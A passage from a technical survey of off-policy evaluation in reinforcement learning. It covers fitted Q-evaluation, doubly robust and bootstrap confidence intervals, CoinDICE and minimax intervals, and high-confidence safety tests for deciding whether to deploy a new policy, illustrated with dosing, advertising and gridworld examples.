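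Suppose a treatment consists of two doses and the candidate policy always gives high ones. In the log, 70% of patients are stable after a high first dose and 30% are worse. After a high second dose, 80% of the stable patients and 60% of the others recover. The estimated recovery rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. Patients who had a low first dose still help to estimate the 80% and the 60%, whereas importance sampling would give them a weight of zero. The method also doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

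Combining patients like this is valid only if the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, which is the *Markov* assumption. Here, a patient who is stable after a low first dose must respond to the second dose the same way as one who is stable after a high first dose. Real records can violate this assumption. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, applied two tests of it to hourly records of blood glucose, food and exercise from diabetes patients. Both tests rejected the assumption until the state covered the last four hours.

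### Bias that more data cannot remove

*Model-based evaluation* estimates the environment first. When there are few states, the analyst counts how often each action in each state led to each next state and averages the rewards. The analyst then computes the candidate's value in this estimated environment, either by working backwards from the last decision or by simulating trajectories. When the states and actions fit in a table, this gives the same estimate as fitted Q-evaluation, which statisticians call the *plug-in* estimate.

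In larger problems, most combinations of state and action never occur in the log, so the analyst has to choose a class of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, to generalise from those that do. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, distrust estimates of this kind because the data generally can't show how far the best function in the class is from the truth. Hao and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming *policy completeness*, which is a stronger condition than the class containing the true Q-function. It requires that the reward function belong to the class and that one backward step from any function in the class give another function in the class.

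Suppose a model overstates a policy's recovery rate by 0.05, and the standard error with 100 patients is also 0.05. A 95% interval then contains the true rate about 83% of the time. With 1,600 patients, the standard error falls to 0.0125 but the bias is still 0.05, so coverage drops to about 2%.

Biases in practice can be much larger. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) simulated candidate policies in learned models and compared the average returns with the true values. In an inventory-control problem, the learned model gave an average return of −101, but the true value was −429. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it gave 1,424, but the true value was 1,976.

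### The doubly robust estimate

The doubly robust estimate uses importance weights to correct a learned value function. For a single decision, each patient contributes

V̂(s) + ρ ( r − Q̂(s, a) ),

where ρ is the ratio of the candidate's to the behaviour policy's action probability, and V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the candidate's actions. In the dosing example from the previous section, 60 of 1,000 patients happened to receive the high dose instead of the expected 50, and 42 of them recovered. Importance weights of 20 give an estimate of 0.84. Suppose a model fitted on other data predicts a recovery rate of 0.65 with the high dose. The model expects 39 recoveries among the 60, so the correction is 20 × (42 − 39) / 1,000 = 0.06 and the estimate is 0.71. A poor model that predicts 0.30 needs a larger correction and gives 0.78. Both estimates are unbiased, but the better model leaves less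 for the large weights to multiply.

Jiang and Li extended the idea to sequences of decisions. Working backwards through each trajectory, they compute

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ ( rₜ + γ Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ),

with D set to zero after the last decision. D₁ is the trajectory's contribution, and the average of these contributions over the log is unbiased if the analyst knows the weights and fits Q̂ on separate data. To avoid wasting data, the analyst can split the log in two, fit Q̂ on each half, apply it to the other half and average the two results.

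The interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Hoeffding's inequality would also work, but Jiang and Li consider such strict bounds too pessimistic in practice. The guaranteed bounds for non-negative returns don't apply directly, because a contribution can be negative even when every return is 0 or 1. For example, with a weight of 20 and a prediction of 0.65, a patient who doesn't recover contributes 0.65 − 20 × 0.65 = −12.35.

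The interval can still be accurate if the analyst has to estimate the weights too. Shi's condition is that the errors in the weights and in the Q-function both shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of observations. The bias depends on the product of the two errors, which then shrinks faster than the standard error. With N = 10,000, N^(−1/4) is 0.1 and the standard error is of the order of 0.01, so the interval can be accurate even when both estimates are fairly rough.

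Even a perfect Q-function removes only the variance due to chance in the logged actions. The variance from random rewards and next states remains, multiplied by the squared weights. Jiang and Li prove that if the state is the patient's entire history, no unbiased estimator can have a variance lower than this remaining variance.

Jiang and Li also tested whether the doubly robust method's smaller standard errors lead to accepting bad policies. In the mountain car problem, they computed a lower bound for each of many candidate policies and switched from a random behaviour policy only if the best bound exceeded that policy's value. The doubly robust bounds led to much better policies than importance sampling, which rarely accepted a candidate very different from the behaviour policy. They then generated bad candidates by minimising the return. With 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust method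 was at least as safe as importance sampling when both subtracted the same number of standard errors.

Like self-normalising, the doubly robust method loses the protection that ordinary importance sampling provides when crucial trajectories are missing. In the earlier example of patients harmed only by 20 high doses in a row, almost every log contains only returns of 1. A Q-function fitted to similar data then predicts 1 everywhere and all the corrections are 0, so the doubly robust estimate is 1 with a standard error of 0.

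### What widens the interval

Fitted Q-evaluation produces one number for the whole log, so the analyst can't take a standard deviation over trajectories as with weighted returns. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for problems with a finite number of states. In large samples, the standard error of the plug-in estimate is σ/√n, where n is the number of trajectories and

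σ² = Σₕ E[ ( dπ(s,a) / dβ(s,a) )² × Var( r + V(s′) | s, a ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions h, and each expectation is over the states and actions that the behaviour policy produces. Here dπ(s,a) is the probability that the candidate reaches state s at decision h and takes action a, dβ(s,a) is the same probability under the behaviour policy, and V(s′) is the candidate's expected return from the next state, s′, onwards.

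An interval is wide when the candidate policy often enters states or takes actions that are rare in the log, particularly if their outcomes are unpredictable. An action with only one possible outcome adds nothing to the variance, even if it is rare, as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes it.

The ratio of visit frequencies can be far smaller than an importance weight. Suppose again that doctors chose each of two treatments half the time over 20 decisions, and the candidate is deterministic. If both policies lead patients to the same states equally often, the ratio is 2 at every decision, while the weight for the whole trajectory is 2²⁰. If the candidate would cure 90% of patients, the variance of its returns is 0.09, and σ² is at most 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. With 10,000 trajectories, the plug-in standard error is then at most about 0.004, compared with about 9.7 for importance sampling.

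That gain depends on patients with different histories reaching the same states. If the state must record the number of high doses so far, and the candidate policy gives only high doses, the states it reaches become half as common in the log with each decision. The ratio then doubles at every step until it equals the full importance weight.

The plug-in estimate can be more precise than the plain average of returns even when the candidate is the behaviour policy itself. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 trajectories, the plug-in estimate's 95% intervals averaged 0.25 in width, against 0.33 for the plain average. The plug-in estimate pools everything that happened after each state across trajectories, instead of using only each trajectory's total return.

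An analyst has to estimate these variances from the log, which is hardest where there is the least data. If doctors gave a particular dose in a given state only once, the log contains one outcome and no variation, so the estimated variance is zero. The interval can therefore be too narrow when the candidate policy relies on a treatment that doctors rarely used.

Correlation between the regressions also affects the interval's width. Hao and colleagues fit the regression for each decision on all the logged rows, which makes sense if the environment doesn't change over time. One unusual row then distorts the predictions for many decisions at once, so the variance formula includes extra terms for the correlation between those errors.

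### Correlation within a trajectory

The bootstrap gives an interval without calculating each term of the formula. Hao and colleagues build a new log with the same number of episodes (trajectories) by drawing whole episodes from the original with replacement. They rerun fitted Q-evaluation on the new log and subtract the original estimate from the result, and they do this 100 times. For a 90% interval, they subtract the 95th percentile of these differences from the original estimate to get the lower end, and the 5th percentile to get the upper end.

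In Cliff Walking, a gridworld where a wrong step can mean a fall, the coverage of these intervals approached 90% as the number of episodes grew. Their widths were close to those calculated from the true error distribution, and they were much narrower than a guaranteed interval based on importance sampling. The intervals were too narrow with only 10 episodes, and Hao and colleagues recommend more than 50. They prove that coverage approaches the stated level in large samples for linear functions under policy completeness.

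Some earlier work resampled single transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A log of 100 patients with 20 decisions each has 2,000 transitions, but those from the same patient may share causes that the log doesn't record. Suppose unrecorded frailty gives any two prediction errors for one patient a correlation of 0.5. The average error then has 10.5 times the variance (1 + 19 × 0.5) that it would have if all 2,000 errors were independent. A 95% interval that ignores this correlation is less than a third as wide as it should be and covers the true value only about 45% of the time. Resampling whole patients keeps each patient's transitions together and gives about the right width, though it can't correct any bias that the frailty causes.

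Resampling transitions can also make intervals far too wide. Hao and colleagues compared the two methods in Cliff Walking, using the same policy as both behaviour policy and candidate. Resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, while resampling transitions gave an irregular and incorrect one. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of a similar problem, also with a single policy, 95% intervals from ten trajectories averaged 117 in width when they resampled transitions and 20 when they resampled episodes.

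The likely cause is that a random selection of transitions may omit the move that ended an episode. In the estimated environment, the policy can then keep moving almost endlessly, losing a point with each move. The problem shrinks as the log grows, and with 500 trajectories the two methods gave nearly identical interval widths and coverage. An analyst with complete trajectories still has little reason to use the transition bootstrap.

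Resampling episodes helps little when there are only a few long ones. The diabetes dataset that Shi analysed has over 1,000 hourly records per patient but only six patients. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their estimate can become accurate as trajectories get longer, even if the number of trajectories stays fixed. Their result bounds the error in terms of unknown constants, so it doesn't directly provide an interval.

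### Regenerating trajectories from a model

Wang and colleagues' *model-based bootstrap* generates new trajectories instead of resampling old ones. The analyst estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the log, then uses these estimates to simulate n new trajectories under the behaviour policy. The analyst repeats the simulation many times and computes the plug-in estimate of the candidate's value from each simulated log. The differences from the original estimate show how much such estimates vary. The simulation uses the behaviour policy because the interval has to reflect how rarely the log contains the candidate's actions. If the behaviour policy is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from counts in the same log.

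A simulated trajectory can join transitions from different patients, so the method also works with fragments of trajectories. It requires a finite number of states and actions, and the behaviour policy must have a nonzero probability of taking any action the candidate policy might take in the same state. Coverage is guaranteed to approach the stated level only as the sample grows.

Wang and colleagues tested 95% intervals on Cliff Walking and on a ten-step, two-state problem whose transition probabilities change over time. In the results below, the candidate policy differed from the behaviour policy. Each cell gives the coverage over 100 simulated logs, then the average interval width.

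| Problem and trajectories | Episode bootstrap | Transition bootstrap | Model-based bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, 50 | 91%, 2.98 | 93%, 3.29 | 89%, 2.13 |
| Two states, 100 | 92%, 1.53 | 93%, 1.77 | 93%, 1.36 |
| Two states, 1,000 | 95%, 0.39 | 94%, 0.39 | 95%, 0.39 |
| Cliff Walking, 50 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 | 72%, 687 |
| Cliff Walking, 100 | 99%, 66.5 | 100%, 264 | 86%, 95.9 |
| Cliff Walking, 200 | 94%, 5.56 | 90%, 5.54 | 88%, 5.57 |
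| Cliff Walking, 1,000 | 94%, 2.47 | 95%, 2.52 | 94%, 2.50 |

With 100 logs per cell, chance can easily move a coverage figure by four percentage points, so 91% and 95% are hardly distinguishable. The model-based bootstrap's coverage of 72%, 86% and 88% in Cliff Walking is clearly too low. Wang and colleagues emphasise that its intervals are shorter, which was true in the two-state problem with small logs. But with 100 trajectories in Cliff Walking, its 95% intervals were wider on average than the episode bootstrap's and still had lower coverage. For a deployment decision with a small log of complete trajectories, the episode bootstrap looks safer.

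### CoinDICE and minimax value intervals

The bootstrap repeats the whole estimation many times, which is slow with neural networks. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) computes an interval by solving just two optimisation problems, one for each end. The method starts from a ratio τ(s,a), which is how often the candidate policy would visit a state-action pair divided by how often that pair appears in the log. The average of τ(s,a) × r over the logged transitions gives the candidate's value as a discounted average reward per step.

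To find τ without knowing the behaviour policy, CoinDICE uses the fact that visits have to balance. The candidate can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from another state. For every feature φ, a chosen numerical description of states and actions, this means that

E[ (1 − γ) φ(s₀, a₀) + τ(s,a) ( γ φ(s′, a′) − φ(s,a) ) ] = 0,

where s₀ is a starting state and the candidate chooses a₀ and a′. If there is one feature for every state-action pair, these equations describe the balance exactly.

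CoinDICE gets its interval by changing the weights of the n logged transitions, which are ordinarily 1/n each. For every set of weights whose statistical distance from equal weights is at most ξ/n, it solves the balance equations and calculates the candidate's value. The lowest and highest values are the ends of the interval. To get the lower end, the optimisation gives more weight to transitions that make the candidate look worse. For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. When estimating just the mean of independent rewards, this gives approximately the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors, since 1.96 is the square root of 3.84.

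The large-sample guarantee assumes that the logged transitions are independent. Dai and colleagues expect the results to extend to long trajectories in which earlier states quickly lose influence. A log of short patient histories may not satisfy that condition, for the same reasons that make the transition bootstrap unreliable.

The choice of features can also bias the interval. With too few features, CoinDICE imposes too few balance equations. It maximises over the ratios that satisfy those equations, so leaving some out can raise the calculated value but not lower it. Dai and colleagues prove that the excess is at most twice the largest error in the features' best approximation of the true Q-function. This bias is dangerous in a safety test because it can push the lower bound above the candidate's true value.

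Dai and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite samples, but it is loose. Even without its terms for the complexity of the function classes, it requires ξ to be about 99 instead of 3.84, which makes the interval roughly five times as wide. Their experiments therefore use the large-sample version.

In FrozenLake, a slippery gridworld, the behaviour policy had a value of 0.24 and the candidate 0.74. Over 200 datasets, CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than importance-sampling intervals based on Student's t, the bootstrap or empirical Bernstein bounds, and their coverage was closer to the stated levels. The evidence with neural networks is weaker. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Dai and colleagues measured coverage against the median estimate of many networks trained on logged data. This comparison excludes approximation error by design, so it doesn't measure how often the intervals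 contained the policy's actual value. Coverage was too low even against the median estimate.

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, address that approximation error. Their estimate uses a value function q and a weighting w of states and actions, and adds q's weighted prediction errors to its prediction. The estimate is correct if either q or w is correct, because a correct q has errors that average zero under every weighting, and a correct w makes the weighted errors cancel any mistake in q. Jiang and Huang let q and w vary over two chosen classes of functions and calculate two values of the estimate, the minimum over q of the maximum over w and the maximum over q of the minimum over w. If either class contains the correct function, the candidate's true value lies between these two numbers, and the distance between them measures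 how misspecified the other class is.

As Dai and colleagues point out, the minimax interval measures approximation error, while CoinDICE's measures statistical error. The minimax interval can stay wide even with unlimited data if one function class is poor, and it can be narrow with very little data, so an analyst needs to add a margin for sampling error.

### Adding synthetic data

A generative model can supply trajectories that the log lacks, but treating them as real data is a mistake. Mandyam and colleagues combined real and synthetic trajectories in an ordinary importance-sampling interval for a sepsis simulator, where the candidate policy's true value was −0.56. The interval was 0.008 wide and missed the true value because the thousands of synthetic trajectories reduced the standard error but not the model's bias.

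Their own method, DR-PPI, uses real data to correct that bias. It splits the log in half and fits a generative model on the first half. The estimate is then

average simulated return + average over the second half of [ w(τ)G(τ) − average simulated return from the same starting state ],

where every simulation follows the candidate. The model's bias enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels on average. The two halves then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of both results. A normal approximation turns its estimated variance into an interval. The guarantee holds in large samples even if the model is poor, provided that the analyst knows the behaviour policy, the log has adequate support, and rewards and weights are bounded. In practice, Mandyam and colleagues sometimes cap large weights, and their theory doesn't account for the resulting bias.

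A second method, CP-Gen, estimates the candidate's value for patients who start in a given state, such as a stage of a disease. It adds an interval for the difference between real and simulated returns to the simulated value. It builds this interval with conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past errors and is covered in a later section. Exact matches between patients are rare, so CP-Gen pools similar starting states and similar return differences. Its guaranteed coverage is below the stated level by an amount that depends on how broadly it pools and on the size of the log.

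DR-PPI's 95% intervals covered the true value in 96% of runs in inventory control, the sepsis simulator and HalfCheetah, and in 98% of runs on hospital records of potassium treatment. CP-Gen's intervals covered it in 98%, 92%, 92% and 94% of runs, respectively. Each test had 50 runs, or 25 for HalfCheetah, which is too few to distinguish 92% from 95%. The hospital test used real outcomes, with patients on lower doses as the log and the results of patients on higher doses as the true value.

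Synthetic data did little to narrow the DR-PPI intervals. In the sepsis simulator, the interval was 1.19 wide, about a fifth narrower than the best interval from importance sampling alone. In inventory control the gain was under 1%, and in the other two problems importance sampling with the bootstrap gave slightly narrower intervals. Judging from the formula, the gains are probably small because DR-PPI applies the large weights to the whole return, whereas Jiang and Li's estimator applies them only to prediction errors. Subtracting a simulation with the same starting state still leaves most of the variance.

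Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing both intervals and using the narrower one, but this can lower coverage. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, the selected one could miss it up to 10% of the time.

Errors in the assumed behaviour policy can also lower coverage. In the inventory problem, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. Mandyam and colleagues raised the assumed probabilities of five actions by 0.02 and lowered those of five others by the same amount. DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 82%, and CP-Gen's from 98% to 84%.

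### How the methods compare

No single experiment compares all these intervals, and most tests use small simulated problems. The table's ranges for the three bootstraps refer to 95% intervals in Wang and colleagues' tests where the candidate policy differed from the behaviour policy.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee at finite sample size | Coverage and width in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode bootstrap of fitted Q-evaluation | Independent episodes, Markov states, support, policy completeness | No | 91–99%; extremely wide in small Cliff Walking logs |
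| Transition bootstrap | As above, with independent transitions | No | 90–100%; up to four times as wide as the episode bootstrap |
| Model-based bootstrap | Finite states and actions, Markov states, support | No | 72–95%; usually narrower in small logs |
| Doubly robust, normal interval | Support, and known weights or accurate fits of both parts | No; Hoeffding's version has one but is very wide | Narrower than importance sampling if Q̂ is good; wider than 10²¹ in two problems where it was not |
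| CoinDICE | Independent transitions, features that can represent the Q-function | Yes, but too loose to be practical | Closer to the stated level and narrower than importance sampling in gridworlds |
| Minimax value interval | Correct class of value functions or of weights | Excludes sampling error | Width measures misspecification |
| DR-PPI | Known behaviour policy, support, bounded weights | No | 96–98%; about as wide as importance sampling |
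| CP-Gen | As DR-PPI, plus smooth policies and dynamics | Yes, minus an error term | 92–98%; width varies greatly by problem |

The doubly robust intervals wider than 10²¹ come from Mandyam and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah and the hospital records, where the learned Q-function was badly wrong. A failure that large is obvious, but a biased value function that gives a narrow interval is harder to detect. A sensible check is to also compute an importance-weighted bound and investigate if the two disagree.

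Shi notes that nearly all of these methods also assume the candidate policy was fixed in advance. An analyst who learns the policy from a log and then computes its interval from the same log can't rely on the stated coverage.

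## Turning a lower bound into a decision to deploy

A lower bound loses its guarantee if the analyst computes it from the same data used to choose the candidate policy. The standard remedy is to set part of the log aside and use it only for the safety test.

### One search, one test

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues built a complete learning algorithm around this test. The user chooses a required performance V₀, usually the baseline's value, and a tolerated error probability δ. The algorithm has four steps:

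1. Put one fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy that should pass the test.
3. Compute the candidate's 1 − δ lower bound from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least V₀. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

For each policy, the search predicts the lower bound the test set would give, allowing for the test set's larger size. A policy that should pass is scored by its estimated value, and any other policy by its predicted bound. Suppose V₀ is 0.58. A policy with an estimate of 0.70 and a predicted bound of 0.50 should fail, so it scores 0.50. A policy with an estimate of 0.64 and a predicted bound of 0.60 should pass, so it scores 0.64 and ranks higher.

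With few trajectories, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training set and then fail the test. A second version of the algorithm therefore keeps the candidate close to the initial policy π₀ by considering only mixtures απ + (1 − α)π₀. With α = 0.5, an action that π₀ takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture. The algorithm picks α by cross-validation, which means repeatedly leaving out part of the training set and scoring policies on it.

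The guarantee is

Pr( the algorithm returns a policy whose value is below V₀ ) ≤ δ.

The guarantee holds however the search works. For any given training set, the candidate is a single policy that does not depend on the test set. If its value is below V₀, it can pass only if its lower bound is above its true value, which happens with probability at most δ. If its value is V₀ or more, passing is not an error. The error probability is therefore at most δ for every training set, and so at most δ overall.

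The guarantee is exact with the truncated bound and approximate with Student's t or the bootstrap. It assumes that the environment will behave as it did when the log was recorded and that V₀ is known. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set V₀ to an estimate of the initial policy's value and ignored the error in that estimate.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the same design to three language models with up to about three billion parameters. They trained each model to be as helpful as possible while keeping an upper bound on its average harmfulness below a limit. They inflated that bound because repeated checks on the training data make a candidate look safer than it is. They then computed a t-based upper bound on held-out prompts and returned the model only if this bound was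 also below the limit. Otherwise they returned "No Solution Found". A language model can answer test prompts before anyone releases it, so this test needs no importance weights. But the harmfulness scores came from a second learned model, and the test doesn't account for that model's mistakes.

### Why the training data cannot serve as the test

Suppose an analyst compares 20 candidates on the whole log and deploys any that passes a 5% test. If all 20 are very slightly worse than the baseline, each has about a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

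1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also biases that estimate upward. Suppose 20 candidate policies all have the same true value as the baseline, 0.58, and the data on each are equivalent to 400 patients. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 0.025. If the estimates are independent, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, which puts it at about 0.626. Its 95% lower bound is then about 0.586, so the chosen policy typically passes even though it is no better than the baseline.

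Estimates from one log are usually correlated because they reuse the same patients, which lowers the 64%. But a learning algorithm may compare many thousands of policies, which raises it. Whatever the correlation, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). An analyst can therefore test k candidates on the same held-out data at δ/k each, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each test may have an error probability of 0.25%.

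*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (Wei, 2026) shows that standard intervals can fail when several policies are tied for best. If two tied policies have independent estimates with the same standard error, the higher estimate is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. The bias and the interval's width shrink at the same rate as the log grows, so more data doesn't fix the coverage. Wei's method re-estimates the best policy sequentially, which loses some precision but keeps the intervals valid under ties.

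### Repeated rounds

A company rarely stops after one improvement. Thomas and colleagues' repeated version, Daedalus, collects new trajectories with the best policy accepted so far, searches for another candidate, tests it, and starts again. Each round has an error probability of at most δ. If Aᵢ is the event that round i accepts a policy worth less than V₀, the union bound over k rounds gives

Pr( A₁ or A₂ or ... or A_k ) ≤ Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) + ... + Pr(A_k) ≤ kδ.

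The paper gives this limit as min{1, 2δ}, apparently a misprint for min{1, kδ}. With δ = 0.05, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in ten rounds could be as high as 50%. A user who wants to keep the overall chance to 5% can allow 0.5% in each of the ten rounds. Alternatively, the user can allow 2.5% in the first round and halve the allowance in each later round, which keeps the total below 5% for any number of rounds.

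Daedalus discards its test data whenever it accepts a policy. Thomas and colleagues preferred a variant that keeps the data, because the test set then grows with every round. But old test data then influence which policies the algorithm proposes later, so the guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues judged this influence to be small compared with how conservative the bounds are.

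### How much data the test needs

Thomas and colleagues ran the single-round algorithm on mountain car with δ = 0.05. With the truncated bound, it found improvements from 900 trajectories, and cross-validation reduced this to 400. Student's t required less data, and the bootstrap required the least. In the repeated version, the bootstrap certified improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. With that many trajectories in the single-round test, the truncated bound never led to a change in policy. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

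The repeated version accepted bad policies in fewer than 0.6% of cases in mountain car, and never in a small gridworld or an advertising simulation, although the test allowed an error rate of 5%. The advertising result averages only ten trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence of a low error rate. The low rate in mountain car doesn't prove that the bounds were too cautious. An error requires both a bad candidate and a bound that fails, so errors will be rare if the search usually proposes good candidates.

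The number of good policies that fail a safety test shows more clearly how cautious the test is. According to *CSPI-MT* (2024), many needless returns to the baseline policy happen because safety tests have too little statistical power. Its method, for policies that treat people above a cut-off, tests several candidates, corrects for the multiple tests, and finds safe improvements more often than existing methods.

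Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, calculates how much of the caution is unavoidable. Wang considers rules that watch logged episodes arrive and stop when the evidence suffices. If the behaviour policy is known and is also the baseline, every rule with an error probability of at most δ needs on average at least

ln(1/δ) / K*

episodes to accept a better candidate. K* measures how easily the log can rule out "no improvement". It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the true distribution of logged episodes and any distribution with the same action probabilities under which the candidate is no better.

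In a version of the dosing example, 70% of patients recover with the high dose and 58% with the low dose, and the candidate gives everyone the high dose. If doctors give the high dose to 5% of patients, K* is about 0.0015, so at δ = 0.05 any valid rule needs at least about 2,050 patients on average to accept the candidate. If doctors choose between the doses with equal probability, the minimum is about 380.

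In small simulated problems, Wang's betting-based rule typically needed 1.1 to 1.6 times the minimum number of episodes. Rules based on empirical Bernstein or on Thomas and colleagues' truncated bound needed 9 to 52 times more episodes, or failed altogether. Most of the older tests' conservatism is therefore avoidable, at least in problems small enough to list every possible episode.

### The advertising study

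*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* follows a deployment decision from the first bound to a check after release. Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator to real records from a large company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of 20 steps, the policy used 31 numbers describing the visitor to choose between two groups of adverts. The return was the number of clicks.

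The baseline received about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the candidate about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. Thomas and colleagues knew both values because they could run the policies in the simulator, but they computed the lower bounds as if the candidate's value were unknown.

| Data | 95% lower bound | Guaranteed gain over 0.0765 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million trajectories from the baseline | 0.077 | 0.7% |
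| 5 million trajectories from the baseline | 0.0803 | 5% |
| The same 5 million and 1 million from the candidate | about 0.081 | about 6% |

After 2 million trajectories the candidate passed the test, but Thomas and colleagues noted that the guaranteed gain might be too small to justify switching policies. They collected another 3 million, deployed the candidate, and retested it on 1 million trajectories it had generated. The paper gives the last bound as 0.81, evidently a typo for about 0.081, since 0.81 would be more than nine times the candidate's true value.

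Waiting lost about 28,500 clicks, because the candidate's true value was 0.0095 clicks per trajectory higher than the baseline's and the baseline's adverts were shown for another 3 million trajectories. Nobody could have known that figure at the time, but a company can estimate it from the candidate's estimated value and compare it with the loss from a mistaken switch.

The study also computed three bounds and used the earlier ones to decide whether to continue. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of three 95% bounds is wrong can be as high as 15%, though all three were correct here. The simulator kept visitors' behaviour constant, so the study can't show whether the bound would still have been correct if tastes had changed between logging and deployment.

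### Learning and testing on the same data

Splitting the log leaves only part of the data for the search and the rest for the test. When improvements are small compared with the noise, the policy that looks best in one part often fails in the other. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids the split by making the search insensitive to any one person's data.

Their method relies on *ε-stability*, an idea from research on data privacy. A randomised search is ε-stable if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome of the search by a factor of at most e^ε. Such a search can't adapt closely to the noise in a particular log, so bounds computed from the same log need only a modest correction. With ε = γ/√n, the analyst gets an overall error probability of δ by computing the bounds at the stricter level

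δ′ = (δ − η) exp( −γ²/2 − γ √( ln(2/η) / 2 ) ),

where η is any number between 0 and δ. Cho and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1. The best choice of η then gives δ′ of about 0.081, a small sacrifice for being able to use every record twice.

SNPL adds random noise to each policy's lower bound and compares the result with a noisy threshold, which makes the search stable. Policies above the threshold go on a shortlist, which could hold up to ten in the experiments. SNPL then computes corrected bounds, without noise, for only the shortlisted policies. It returns the policy with the highest estimated value among those that pass, or the baseline if none passes.

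The guarantee can cover several outcomes at once, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy meets the required level on every outcome the user has chosen to protect. One version of SNPL guarantees this at any sample size, while a less conservative version guarantees it only in large samples. Both versions apply to problems with a single decision per person and a finite list of policies.

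Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on a technology company's randomised trial of text messages, with 2,949 possible policies. An acceptable policy had to improve user retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 observations and a guarantee that holds at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs. Data splitting and a Bonferroni correction over all the policies each found one in at most 34%. SNPL made no errors when judged against the "true" values, but those were themselves estimates.

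Data splitting did worst with the large-sample bounds and logs of 500 observations or fewer. When the search used 75% of such a log, up to 44% of the policies it returned broke a requirement, although the permitted error probability was 10%. That split left at most 125 people in the test set, which is too few for a normal approximation.

SNPL loses its advantage when improvements are easy to detect. Cho and colleagues also simulated a problem with a much stronger signal and 1,000 observations, and measured how often each method returned something other than the baseline. No method made an error.

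| Method | 500 policies | 1,000 policies | 2,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni over all policies | 63% | 54% | 54% |
| Split, 25% for the search | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| Split, 50% for the search | 40% | 38% | 40% |
| Split, 75% for the search | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| SNPL | 19% | 23% | 20% |

The added noise and the small shortlist do more harm than good here. The table also supports Thomas and colleagues' decision to use only a fifth of the log for the search, since the test detected more improvements when the split left more data for it.

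### Keeping the baseline where good policies disagree

A candidate doesn't have to replace the baseline for everyone. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let a learned policy abstain for some patients, who then receive whatever the baseline would give them. Their algorithm handles a single choice between two treatments:

1. On half of the data, find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies that come close to it.
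2. For each of those close rivals, make a version that abstains wherever the rival disagrees with the leader.
3. On the other half, pick the version with the highest estimated value, counting each abstention as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus p.

The chosen policy's value, bonuses included, falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

( d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( p n κ² ),

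with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d measures how complex the policies are, and κ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy gave either treatment. This limit shrinks roughly as 1/n, whereas ordinary policy learning generally achieves only 1/√n. But the bonus exists only in the calculation, and a poor baseline may do worse than choosing between the treatments at random. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the combined policy beats the baseline.

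Sawarni and colleagues use a safety test to provide that guarantee. They run the algorithm on training data with abstention bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and replace abstentions with the baseline's choices. They then test the five resulting policies on held-out data, each at level δ/5. They start with the smallest bonus, which encourages abstention least, and return the first policy that passes. The test uses a normal approximation, so it controls error only approximately.

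Abstaining makes the test easier to pass because a patient whom both policies treat alike adds no noise to the estimated difference between them. If the noise per patient is similar and the candidate changes treatment for only 20% of patients, the standard error of the difference is about 45% (√0.2) of what it would be if it changed treatment for everyone. A candidate that changes treatment only for the patients who gain most can therefore pass with much less data.

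In simulations with δ = 0.05, this procedure kept its error rate at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more observations, it improved on the baseline more often than two versions of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm did, and by more on average. With 500 or fewer, just testing the policy with the highest estimate worked better, probably because the procedure's five tests and further split leave too little data for each step.

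### Choosing δ and the required performance

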